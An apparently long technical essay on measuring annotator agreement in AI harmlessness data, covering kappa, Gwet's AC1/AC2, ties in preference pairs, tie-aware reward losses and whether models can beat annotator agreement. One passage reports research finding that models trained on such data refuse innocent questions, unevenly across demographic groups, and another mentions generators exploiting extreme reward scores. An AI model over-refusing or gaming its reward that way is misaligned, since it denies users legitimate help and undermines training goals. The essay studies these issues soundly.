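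An annotator who is 90% accurate makes the same errors as someone who knows the answer for 80% of responses and tosses a coin for the other 20%. Two such annotators both know the answer for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of responses. On the remaining 36%, at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. Luck therefore accounts for 18 of their 82 percentage points of agreement, whatever the prevalence of harmful responses.

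When 2% of responses are harmful, kappa subtracts 79.5 points for chance agreement, so Zhao and colleagues are right that it vastly overstates how much agreement is due to luck. Gwet's coefficient subtracts 20.5 points, which is close to the actual amount. Gwet's coefficient is less accurate on a balanced sample, where both coefficients subtract 50 points.

Krippendorff's point holds despite this calculation. Removing the last 20 harmful responses leaves none in the sample, so every "harmful" label is now a mistake. The annotators still agree on 82% of the responses. Kappa is 0, while AC1 reaches 0.78, its highest value for these annotators.

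The disagreement over which coefficient to use is largely about what it should measure. Gwet's AC1 better indicates whether annotators were guessing, while kappa and alpha better indicate whether the labels distinguish harmful responses from safe ones. The latter matters more for harmlessness data because a model has to learn that distinction from the labels.

Researchers can't interpret kappa and AC1 values on the same scale. Geijer and colleagues warn that the verbal labels many researchers attach to kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", are inappropriate for AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues applied them to both coefficients, and so described one pair's diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder as moderately reliable by kappa and substantially reliable by AC1.

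### Llama 2's safety ratings

Meta's evaluation of Llama 2 is a prominent example of harm judgements with a high AC2. Touvron and colleagues collected responses from several models to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, and a majority vote decided whether the response counted as a violation. Agreement, measured by AC1 or AC2, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches of annotations. The average AC2 for Llama 2-Chat responses was 0.92. The researchers interpreted these scores as high agreement about safety.

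They also noticed that scores were lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna, and higher for models with few, such as Llama 2-Chat, Falcon and ChatGPT. Annotators may have found the safer models easier to judge. But AC1 would follow the same pattern even if they judged every model equally well, just as it rises from 0.64 to 0.77 for the 90% annotators. So the scores don't show that annotators were more reliable on Llama 2-Chat than on Vicuna.

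An AC2 of 0.92 rules out annotators as careless as those in the example if AC2 behaves like AC1, which never exceeds 0.78 for such annotators. But many violation labels could still be wrong. Suppose 4% of a model's responses are violations, and annotators catch all of them but wrongly flag 4% of the safe responses. AC1 would be 0.91 and kappa 0.49, and 49% of individual violation labels would be wrong. Taking the majority of three annotators, as Meta did, would cut that to about 10% if their mistakes were independent. The published violation rates are therefore more trustworthy than any single annotator's labels, though AC2 doesn't show by how much.

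An AC2 of 0.92 mixes agreement about safety with agreement about quality, because ratings of 3, 4 and 5 all meant that a response was safe and differed only in how helpful or otherwise good it was. AC2 gives partial credit for ratings that are close, typically according to the number of steps between them. A disagreement between 2 and 3 about whether a response was a violation would then get the same credit as a disagreement between 4 and 5 about quality alone.

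### When AC2 and alpha disagree

Ford and colleagues published both coefficients for their 2026 harm ratings, along with how often annotators used each point on the five-point scale. Three of their eight models are enough to show the problem:

| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
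| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |

Annotators' ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5 were the most consistent of any model's when measured by AC2, but the second least consistent, after GPT-5's, when measured by alpha. Ford and colleagues explain the gap by noting that annotators who disagreed about the Claude models and GPT-5 were usually one step apart, a difference that AC2 penalizes only lightly.

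Leniency towards near misses is only part of the explanation, since alpha can allow for them too on an ordered scale. The coefficients also compare disagreement with different baselines, and alpha uses the spread of the ratings. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings were at the bottom of the scale, so even one-step differences were large relative to that spread.

AC2 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when annotators rate at random. Suppose random ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses used each point on the scale as often as the real annotators did. Their AC2 would be about 0.92 if credit falls with the square of the distance between two ratings, a common choice, and about 0.88 if it falls in proportion to the distance. Alpha would be close to 0 in both cases. The real AC2 of 0.964 is better than random, but by far less than it appears. For GPT-4o, random ratings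 would give an AC2 of about 0.77 under the squared weights, so its real score of 0.948 is much stronger evidence of agreement.

GPT-4o's ratings also show that a dominant category doesn't always make alpha low. Annotators gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest harm rating equally often, but about 9% of GPT-4o's ratings were in the top two levels of harm, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's remaining ratings were "mildly harmful". Annotators can agree more easily on clear cases of severe harm. GPT-4o's many refusals may also have raised its alpha, if they counted as a separate level.

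### What a dataset should publish

For two annotators, the most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts: how many items both called harmful, how many both called safe, how many only the first called harmful, and how many only the second did. Readers can calculate kappa, AC1, the bias index and agreement per category from these four numbers, but they can't recover the table from a single coefficient. With three annotators, the equivalent is the number of items that received zero, one, two and three votes for "harmful". For an ordered scale, it is a table of how often each pair of ratings occurred together.

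A smaller step is to report raw agreement beside the coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this because alpha and kappa can be low or unstable when one answer dominates, as when almost no response is a refusal. *DistressBench* also asked its clinicians whether each turn of a conversation was safe, then discarded the ratings because kappa was only about 0.03. The clinicians may still have agreed most of the time if almost every turn was safe, but readers cannot check because the paper reports neither raw agreement nor prevalence for these ratings.

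Researchers should report agreement on the label "harmful" separately, because a large number of easy safe responses can hide disagreement about it in the overall figure. The separate figure will be imprecise when few items are harmful. A sample of 100 responses from the 2% example would contain two or three that both annotators flagged.

Datasets with several kinds of harm need these numbers for each kind, because pooling can inflate kappa as easily as rarity can depress it. Suppose annotators mark one yes-or-no criterion as met 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, in both cases without reading the response. Kappa is 0 for each criterion. When the two sets of labels are pooled, half of them are "met", agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.81. The annotators appear skilled because they know which criterion they are marking. This probably explains part of the gap in *DistressBench*, where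 the clinicians' kappa was 0.64 on all judgements together and averaged 0.43 across the separate criteria.

Moons and Vandervieren offer a better way to combine categories when an annotator can tick more than one, as in the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. They calculate A and E for each category, add up A − E across the categories, and divide by the sum of 1 − E. This correctly gives 0 in the example of the two criteria. But 1 − E is small for a rare category, so a rare but serious harm has little influence on the total and still needs a separate figure.

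Prevalence is the hardest of these numbers to supply, because the share of responses labelled harmful can differ from the share that are harmful. The annotators who are right 90% of the time flag 11.6% of a sample in which only 2% is harmful. Prevalence can't be worked out from their table of counts alone, because the same table would result if 52% of the responses were harmful and the annotators noticed only 22% of them but never flagged a safe one. Most "harmful" labels are false alarms in the first case, whereas in the second they are all correct but most harmful responses are labelled safe.

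Three labels per item are in principle enough to tell these cases apart if annotators make mistakes independently. Otherwise, a developer can have experts check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses and publish the error rate for each.

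## What happens to agreement when two responses are equally harmful or equally safe?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about a flatmate who steals her food. One response suggests asking him to stop, and the other suggests writing her name on the containers. Neither is harmful, so an annotator who has to pick the more harmful one can only guess or decide on other grounds. Two annotators who guess will agree half the time. A dataset with many such pairs will therefore have low agreement even if its annotators are excellent judges of harm. Letting annotators answer "tie" or dropping the tied pairs raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

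### How common are ties?

The safety data for Llama 2 gives a rough upper limit on how often two responses are equally safe or equally harmful. Touvron and colleagues had annotators choose between responses from two versions of the model and record whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and one of each appeared in 18%. The researchers left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the share of mixed pairs that annotators saw was somewhat higher than 18%.

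Up to 82% of the pairs could therefore be ties, but the real share must be lower. Two safe responses are often equally safe, but one unsafe response can be much more harmful than another. For example, putting rat poison in the flatmate's sandwich is far worse than putting chilli sauce in it.

Pairs in which both responses are harmful also seem to be common in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful and judged 43.7% of them harmful. If the crowdworkers chose correctly, the rejected response in each of those pairs was at least as harmful. The researchers call this an "illusion of choice", because the label makes the less harmful response look like a good one.

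Only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. The audit covered only the chosen responses, so it doesn't show how many pairs had two safe ones. Some prompts could hardly have led to anything but two safe responses, such as one asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

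Language models find far fewer ties when they judge quality. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) used two models to judge whether the responses in each of Anthropic's roughly 160,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were equally good. Llama 3 70B rated 847 pairs as equally good (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B rated 3,553 (about 2%). These figures don't contradict the ones for Llama 2, because two responses can be equally safe without being equally good. Even for quality, the models' standard was probably too strict. In one pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses consist of a question about what kind. Ten reward models from an earlier study gave those two responses almost identical scores on average.

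### Guessing lowers agreement

Suppose half of all pairs are ties that annotators settle by tossing a coin, and annotators are right 90% of the time on the rest. They agree on 50% of the ties and 82% of the other pairs, or 66% overall. Kappa is 0.32, compared with 0.64 without the ties.

More generally, if a share t of the pairs are ties, then for these annotators

κ = 0.64 × (1 − t)

Ties could explain all of the low agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails. These annotators would produce the 61% agreement that Ji and colleagues reported if 66% of the pairs were ties. But less accurate annotators would produce the same figure with no ties if they were right 73% of the time on every pair. In the first case, the labels are very good on a third of the pairs and worthless on the rest, while in the second, every label has a 27% chance of being wrong.

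Collecting three labels per pair wouldn't show which case is true. When annotators choose between two responses, the rate at which two annotators agree determines the rate at which all three agree, so it is 41% in both cases. Ten labels per pair would help, because all ten annotators would agree on 12% of pairs in the first case but on less than 5% in the second.

### Allowing or dropping ties

With a "tie" option, annotators have three possible answers, and chance agreement depends on how often they use each one. If 20% of answers are ties and the rest are evenly split between the two responses, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.36. Observed agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.61. If 70% of answers are ties, chance agreement is 0.535, and the same 75% gives a kappa of 0.46. Kappa falls in the same way when nearly all responses are safe.

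Researchers can also drop the ties, which changes the figure much more. Suppose the same annotators judge the same pairs, half of which are true ties, and may answer "tie". They do so for 80% of the true ties and choose at random for the rest. On pairs with a real difference, they choose correctly 85% of the time, choose wrongly 5% of the time, and answer "tie" the other 10% of the time. If they had to choose, they would choose at random for that 10% and be right 90% of the time overall, as before.

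| How researchers treat ties | Pairs counted | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must choose | 100% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Both may answer "tie" | 100% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Drop pairs that the first annotator calls a tie; the second must choose | 55% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Drop pairs that either annotator calls a tie | 42.5% | 88% | 0.75 |

The annotators' judgement is identical in all four rows. The same people could therefore produce 88% agreement in a paper that reports it "excluding ties" and 66% in one that uses forced choice. To compare the two figures, readers need to know how many pairs each paper dropped and whose answers determined which ones.

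The third row resembles Anthropic's 2022 dataset, from which the researchers dropped the weakest preferences. Pairs that the crowdworkers found close therefore can't explain why the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. The remaining explanations are mistakes, different ideas of harm, and pairs that only the researchers found close.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

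Touvron and colleagues kept the close pairs and recorded how close they were. Their annotators had to choose a response, then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers tested two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, on held-out safety pairs:

| Annotator's preference | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
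|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |

The overall accuracy of 64.5% mostly reflects the mix of pairs in the test set. The same model would have scored 94.3% on a test set made up only of "significantly better" pairs, but the overall accuracy implies that those were at most 24% of the pairs.

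Suppose the decline in the safety model's accuracy came entirely from annotators guessing, and the model matched 94.3% of the labels that reflect a real difference and 50% of the guesses. Guesses would then account for 41% of the "better" labels, 65% of the "slightly better" ones and 88% of the "negligibly better" ones. These are probably overestimates, because a model can also miss small but real differences. Touvron and colleagues report that human annotators also agreed more often on pairs with distinct responses, and consider accuracy on those pairs the most important for improving the chatbot.

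### What ties teach a reward model

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random labels on tied pairs do little harm on average, because an even split of labels favours a score gap of zero, which is correct for a tie. A single label still pushes the two scores apart, but labels on similar pairs push in both directions and cancel out. However, a model trained for too long may memorise individual random labels. Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass over the data, because longer training could lead to overfitting.

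Annotators who break ties by some other feature do more damage. Suppose 70% of them prefer the politer of two equally safe responses. Training then adds 0.85 points to a response's score for politeness, and the model will apply that bonus to pairs that differ in harm too. A small difference in harm that leads 60% of annotators to choose the safer response adds only 0.41 points. If the two effects add up, a slightly more harmful but politer response scores higher. Collecting more labels would only make the model's estimate of the politeness bonus more precise.

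A shared preference for politer responses also raises agreement. If each annotator picks the politer response in 70% of ties, two annotators agree on 58% of ties instead of 50%. If half the pairs are ties, overall agreement rises from 66% to 70% and kappa from 0.32 to 0.40, even though the labels are worse for training.

There is some evidence that annotators judged safety partly by helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues added 10% helpfulness data to the training mix for their safety reward model, which particularly improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. That makes sense if annotators who saw no difference in safety chose the more useful response. The helpfulness model was also only 1.7 points less accurate on safety pairs than the safety model, but this is weaker evidence because the helpfulness model had also trained on some safety data.

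Models trained on Anthropic's data may learn a different shortcut. Chehbouni and colleagues find it understandable that crowdworkers preferred a failed response to a toxic one, but warn that a model could learn to fail. They also found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. Their experiments with three older language models showed that training on the dataset can lead models to refuse innocent questions, and to refuse more for some demographic groups than for others. The experiments don't isolate the effect of ties, but they show that a model can learn features of harmlessness data that are unrelated to harm.

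### Two formulas with room for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties decades ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge can't perceive a difference below a certain threshold and declares a tie instead. In their model, the probability that an annotator prefers the first response is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The probability of preferring the second response has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At ν = 3, two responses with equal scores tie half the time.

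Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. To keep the odds between the two responses the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. His model and Rao and Kupper's give different predictions when one response is better than the other. If both models are set so that equal responses tie half the time, and the first response has a lead of 2 points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that 71% of annotators prefer it, 25% call a tie and 4% prefer the other. Davidson's predicts 53%, 39% and 7%.

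Researchers have used models that allow ties for human judgements of harm outside AI. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley--Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies Rao and Kupper's formula to comparisons by judges who assessed the level of honour-based abuse in different local areas and sometimes couldn't tell two areas apart.

Liu and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how forced choice affects a reward model's scores. They assumed that annotators who see a tie toss a coin, and proved that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model then underestimates the gaps between scores. With ν = 3, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.6. Under Davidson's model, with the same rate of ties, it would shrink to exactly 1.

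Whether the smaller gap is a mistake depends on how the score is used. The gap predicts forced choices correctly, and the safer response still scores higher. But if only the safety gaps had shrunk, a developer who combined safety and helpfulness scores would give safety too little weight.

The Llama 2 researchers accounted for strength of preference with a loss that required the chosen response to win by a margin, which was larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. For a pair marked "significantly better", the probability in this loss has the same form as the probability of a win in Rao and Kupper's model. The margin makes the model separate distinct responses more widely, but the loss still treats the annotator's choice on a "negligibly better / unsure" pair as a real preference.

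### Does training on ties help?

Developers often discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta did so for Llama 3. They tested the alternatives on translation and summarisation using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

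Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version labelled as the winner, made the trained models worse at both tasks. The same pairs did not make the models worse when the researchers labelled them as ties and used Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula.

Leaving ties out of training also made models worse at recognising them. The researchers tested whether trained models could tell new clear pairs from new tied ones. In the best setting for Rao and Kupper's formula, a model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties. A model trained on both kinds of pair with the tie-aware loss recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. The model that had never seen a tie usually strongly favoured one of two nearly identical translations. A harmlessness model with the same flaw would rate one of two equally safe responses as much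 more harmful than the other. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports the same problem in reward models for video. The standard loss often produced sizeable score gaps between tied videos, and a tie-aware loss brought those gaps close to zero.

A simpler method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each tie a label of one half, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Labeling ties by coin flip has the same effect on average but adds randomness. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) tested the one-half label on data labeled by a strong reward model. When the labels could include ties, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 76.7% to 80.2% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model.

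The same paper varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. Accuracy on that benchmark barely changed when ties replaced up to three quarters of the clear pairs, staying between 75% and 78% for Llama and between 82% and 85% for Gemma. When every pair was a tie, both models fell below 50%, because a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score. The paper argues that Rao and Kupper's formula is unnecessary for reward models, which don't need to predict how often people will call a tie.

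Other results are less clear. Liu and colleagues corrected the scores of a very small model for the shrinkage they had derived, and its accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from 53% to 60%. A larger model with the same correction won 56% of comparisons against ordinary DPO with one AI judge and 54% with another. But the judges were asked which response was more helpful, so the result doesn't show that the model became safer. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen in simple games and puzzles, and found only small and inconsistent differences when it included ties.

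In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the full range of answers, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". The model learns where the boundaries between these answers lie, including how small a score gap must be to count as equal. On a standard benchmark, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When it ranked the wrong response higher, the average gap was 0.50 points, compared with 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the difference in gap size may be due to scale, since the method also discourages boundaries that are far apart, which may keep all scores closer together.

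The safety results depended on the benchmark. The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets and compared their main method with five others. The main method had the best safety score in five of the six combinations of model and dataset on one benchmark, but in only two of the six on the other.

For harm, it probably matters whether a tie is between two safe responses or two unsafe ones. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for video, adds ties between good samples to stop the model from giving a few of them extreme scores, which a video generator could then exploit. It doesn't add ties between bad samples, because that could make the reward model worse at telling them apart. By the same reasoning, treating the Llama 2 pairs with two safe responses (47% of the data) as ties would lose little information about harm, but doing so for the pairs with two unsafe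 responses (35%) would teach the model that both are equally harmful even when one is much worse.

### When principles conflict or do not decide

A pair can also be hard to judge because each response is better in a different way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate such pairs from real ties. It took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, from an earlier project. GPT-4o then decided which response in each pair, if either, better followed each principle. The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

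The researchers sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Indifference is the closest of these to a tie. Conflict occurred in 15 to 20% of pairs, and the annotators' choices there weren't random. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to side with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave the least weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, although no principle always prevailed. A "tie" button would be the wrong remedy for conflicting pairs because it would hide which principle an annotator puts first.

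Reward models learned much of this ranking. The researchers trained two on Anthropic's data, and these put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the crowdworkers. The researchers then used the reward models to train two chatbots. The share of pairs for which the chatbots' choices implied the opposite order went from 69% to 71% for one and from 39% to 44% for the other, so the training brought neither closer to the crowdworkers.

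Even when the principles didn't conflict, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the response that the consensus opposed in 28.9% of cases, and the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF went against the consensus in 14.0%. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. One of the 21 principles is enough to create a consensus, even if it only slightly favours a response, so some of these pairs may be close to ties. GPT-4o's verdicts may also be wrong. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against them in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%.

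The models' lower rates don't show that they judged more carefully than the crowdworkers. The models could decline to choose, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which they chose. The crowdworkers had to pick a response every time, and only their weakest preferences were missing from the data.

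## Can a model predict annotators' choices better than annotators predict each other's?

Yes, a model can predict an annotator's choices better than a second annotator does. When two annotators disagree, either may have made a mistake or hold an unusual opinion. A model that has learned to predict the majority choice avoids the second annotator's mistakes and unusual opinions, so it can match the first annotator more often. Agreement still limits the model's accuracy, but the limit is usually higher than the agreement rate. If annotators agree on 63% of pairs, the highest possible accuracy is between 63% and 75.5%. It is 63% if annotators split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, and 75.5% if the same share of annotators is in the minority on every pair.

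### From agreement to a ceiling

For the flatmate pair, a model that always picks the note matches a random annotator 70% of the time, while two random annotators agree only 58% of the time. To extend this comparison to a whole dataset, we need a measure of how one-sided each split is. For a pair with annotator split q, let

d = |2q − 1|

This is 0 when annotators split evenly, 1 when they are unanimous, and 0.4 for the flatmate pair. The more popular response gets a share (1 + d)/2 of the choices and the other gets (1 − d)/2. Two random annotators therefore agree with probability

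((1 + d)/2)² + ((1 − d)/2)² = (1 + d²)/2

The best possible prediction is the more popular response, which matches one annotator with probability (1 + d)/2. Write E[d] for the average of d over all pairs (not to be confused with E, the chance agreement in kappa). Then

A = (1 + E[d²])/2

C = (1 + E[d])/2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so C is at least as high as A. There is also an upper limit, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. E[d] is therefore at most √E[d²], which equals √(2A − 1). Together, the two limits give

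A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

| Observed agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 65.8% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

If two annotators agree 63% of the time, the maximum accuracy of a model predicting an annotator's choices is between 63% and 75.5%. It is lowest if annotators are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and choose at random, with even odds, on the rest, in which case a perfect model does no better than a second annotator. It is highest if every pair splits 75.5% to 24.5%, because the model can always predict the majority choice. Most datasets presumably fall somewhere in between, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where.

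Ties lower the ceiling on a model's accuracy because the model can only guess which of two tied responses an annotator will choose. If ties explain all of the low agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails, the ceiling is about 64%. If there are no ties and annotators are equally accurate on every pair, it is 73%.

Kappa follows the same pattern. If chance agreement is one half, the annotators' kappa with each other is E[d²], and a perfect model's kappa with one annotator is E[d]. The model's kappa is therefore between the annotators' kappa and the square root of that kappa. If the annotators' kappa is 0.16, for example, the model's can be as high as 0.40.

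An actual model may still fall short of the annotators' agreement rate. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, the model beats that rate only if it picks the more popular response more often than a typical annotator does. At 63% agreement, it would have to pick the more popular response on more than 75.5% of pairs.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats annotators as interchangeable, so the agreement figure and the test labels must come from the same population of annotators. The agreement figure and the model's accuracy must also be measured on the same kind of pairs. Agreement among crowdworkers on random pairs doesn't limit how well a model can predict experts' choices, or crowdworkers' choices on pairs with an obvious answer.

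Annotators must also choose independently. Suppose a supervisor tosses a coin for each pair and tells everyone the result, and they all use it to choose. They agree 100% of the time, but a model that sees only the responses can't beat 50%. Any hint that the annotators share and the model lacks, such as an earlier label on the screen, can have a similar but weaker effect.

Finally, the model must not be told who labelled each pair. If half the annotators always consider physical harm worse and the other half always consider humiliation worse, the flatmate pair splits evenly and the accuracy ceiling is 50%. A model told which annotator it was predicting could be right every time.

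This last assumption may fail for Anthropic's 2022 data. Crowdworkers judged responses to prompts they had written themselves, and about 20 of them produced much of the data. A model could learn to recognise some of them by their style or favourite subjects and predict their personal tastes. Its accuracy on their labels could exceed the ceiling for a model that predicted only what crowdworkers choose on average.

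### The claim that agreement is the limit

Researchers outside AI safety have often treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on how well a model can perform. *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (2005) describes a study of curators who read biology papers and record what genes do, using terms from a standard vocabulary. To learn how well software could be expected to do the same job, the researchers had three curators annotate 30 papers that a colleague had already annotated. They found a 39% chance that two curators would select exactly the same term.

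A model could in principle predict annotators' choices with much better than 39% accuracy. With more than two options, the chance that two annotators agree, A, is the sum of the squared shares of all the options, so it is at least the square of the largest share. The largest share is also the highest accuracy a model can reach, so a model's maximum accuracy lies between A and √A. If each annotation were a choice of a single term, 39% agreement would allow an accuracy of up to 62%.

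The evidence that annotator agreement limits classifier performance is often that classifiers fail to exceed it. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, performance came close to the annotators' agreement on three datasets and remained below it on three others. This could be because agreement is the limit or because the classifiers were not very good.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that annotator agreement limits how well a machine can perform. They searched the literature on language processing and had a professional search service do the same. They found six papers that stated the claim outright, but none of the six cited a source for it, and they found no source that established it.

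They also looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. For these systems, the median annotator agreement was 0.75 and the median system performance was 0.836. Most other systems in their data did worse than the annotators, with a median agreement of 0.76 and a median performance of 0.59.

Some of the 20 counterexamples are weaker than they look. Researchers usually compared a system's F1 score, which balances missed items against false alarms, with the annotators' kappa. Kappa subtracts chance agreement and F1 doesn't, so F1 can be higher even when the system agrees with people no more often than they agree with each other. The two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not when they choose between two labels. One of the six papers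 concerned lie detection in court, where the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Whether a witness lied doesn't depend on what the annotators guess, so their agreement doesn't limit how well a system can detect lies.

Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results aren't noise because agreement and performance were strongly correlated across them (0.81). But they had selected these results because performance exceeded agreement. When agreement is high, only a high-performing system can exceed it, so this selection would produce some correlation even if the two were unrelated. The correlation across all the systems they examined, which doesn't have this problem, was 0.51. It shows that systems tend to do better on data where annotators agree more, but not that they can outperform the annotators.

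A study of medical billing provides a cleaner counterexample. Farkas and Szarvas (2008), in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, built software to assign diagnosis codes to radiology reports. Three human coders had labelled the same reports. Because the researchers used F1 for every comparison, we can compare the results directly:

| | Agreement with the other two coders | Agreement with the software |
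|---|---|---|
| First coder | 75.8 and 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Second coder | 75.8 and 72.7 | 82.8 |
| Third coder | 67.3 and 72.7 | 79.0 |

Each coder agreed more with the software than with either colleague. The researchers had developed the software on the three coders' majority labels, which left out much of what was unique to each coder. Farkas and Szarvas suspect that the coders followed the habits of different health institutes. Even a simpler version, based mostly on the official coding guide, agreed with the coders slightly more on average than the coders agreed with each other.

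### Simulations with known annotators

Real datasets don't show how annotators reach their choices, so Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated annotators in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In their first experiment, each item had a number, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators labelled the item positive with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), the same logistic function that reward models use. They trained a model on 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 new items that both annotators had labelled.

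Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. With these probabilities, the formulas for A and C give almost the same values, E[d²] = 0.17 and E[d] = 0.35. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, whereas the annotators often gave the less likely one.

Richie and colleagues made their second experiment more realistic by varying how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds for a positive label differed, and how much they relied on a second number that the model couldn't see. In half the simulations, they also made the model choose its answers partly at random. The model beat the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations.

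Differences between annotators' thresholds helped the model. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, which is closer to each annotator's threshold than the two are to each other. For harm, a model could therefore appear to do well compared with annotators by learning a compromise between two standards, even if neither side would give up its own.

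Annotators predicted each other's choices better than the model did in eight cases. In seven of them, the model chose partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent, had identical thresholds and relied substantially on the hidden number, so they agreed for reasons the model couldn't learn. A harmlessness model reads the same text as the annotators, but it may lack knowledge they share, such as the meaning of a new slang term for a drug. Its accuracy could then be lower than their agreement even with unlimited training data.

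### Can a model be more accurate than its annotators?

A model can match annotators more often than they match each other without being more accurate than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to test whether a model is more accurate than its annotators when nobody knows the correct answers. The method compares an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

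The agreement rate, A, sets the upper limit. If each annotator is right with probability a and their errors are independent, two annotators are both right with probability a². They agree whenever both are right, so A is at least a², and a is at most √A. The limit still holds if annotators tend to be right about the same items, because they then agree more often.

To find the lower limit on the model's accuracy, the researchers combine several annotators' labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model matches the result. They prove that the model is right at least that often, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

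Xu and colleagues applied this to two standard language tasks. The first was labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They estimated that the average annotator was at most 93.9% accurate, while the best model matched the combined labels 97.1% of the time. With only 1,821 test sentences, they had 62% confidence that the model was better. The second task was deciding whether two sentences contradicted each other, one followed from the other, or neither. On 10,000 pairs, the average annotator's limit was 87.9% and the best model reached 91.9%, which gave more than 99.9% confidence that the model was better. When the film reviews had five levels of sentiment instead of two, no model qualified as better than the average annotator.

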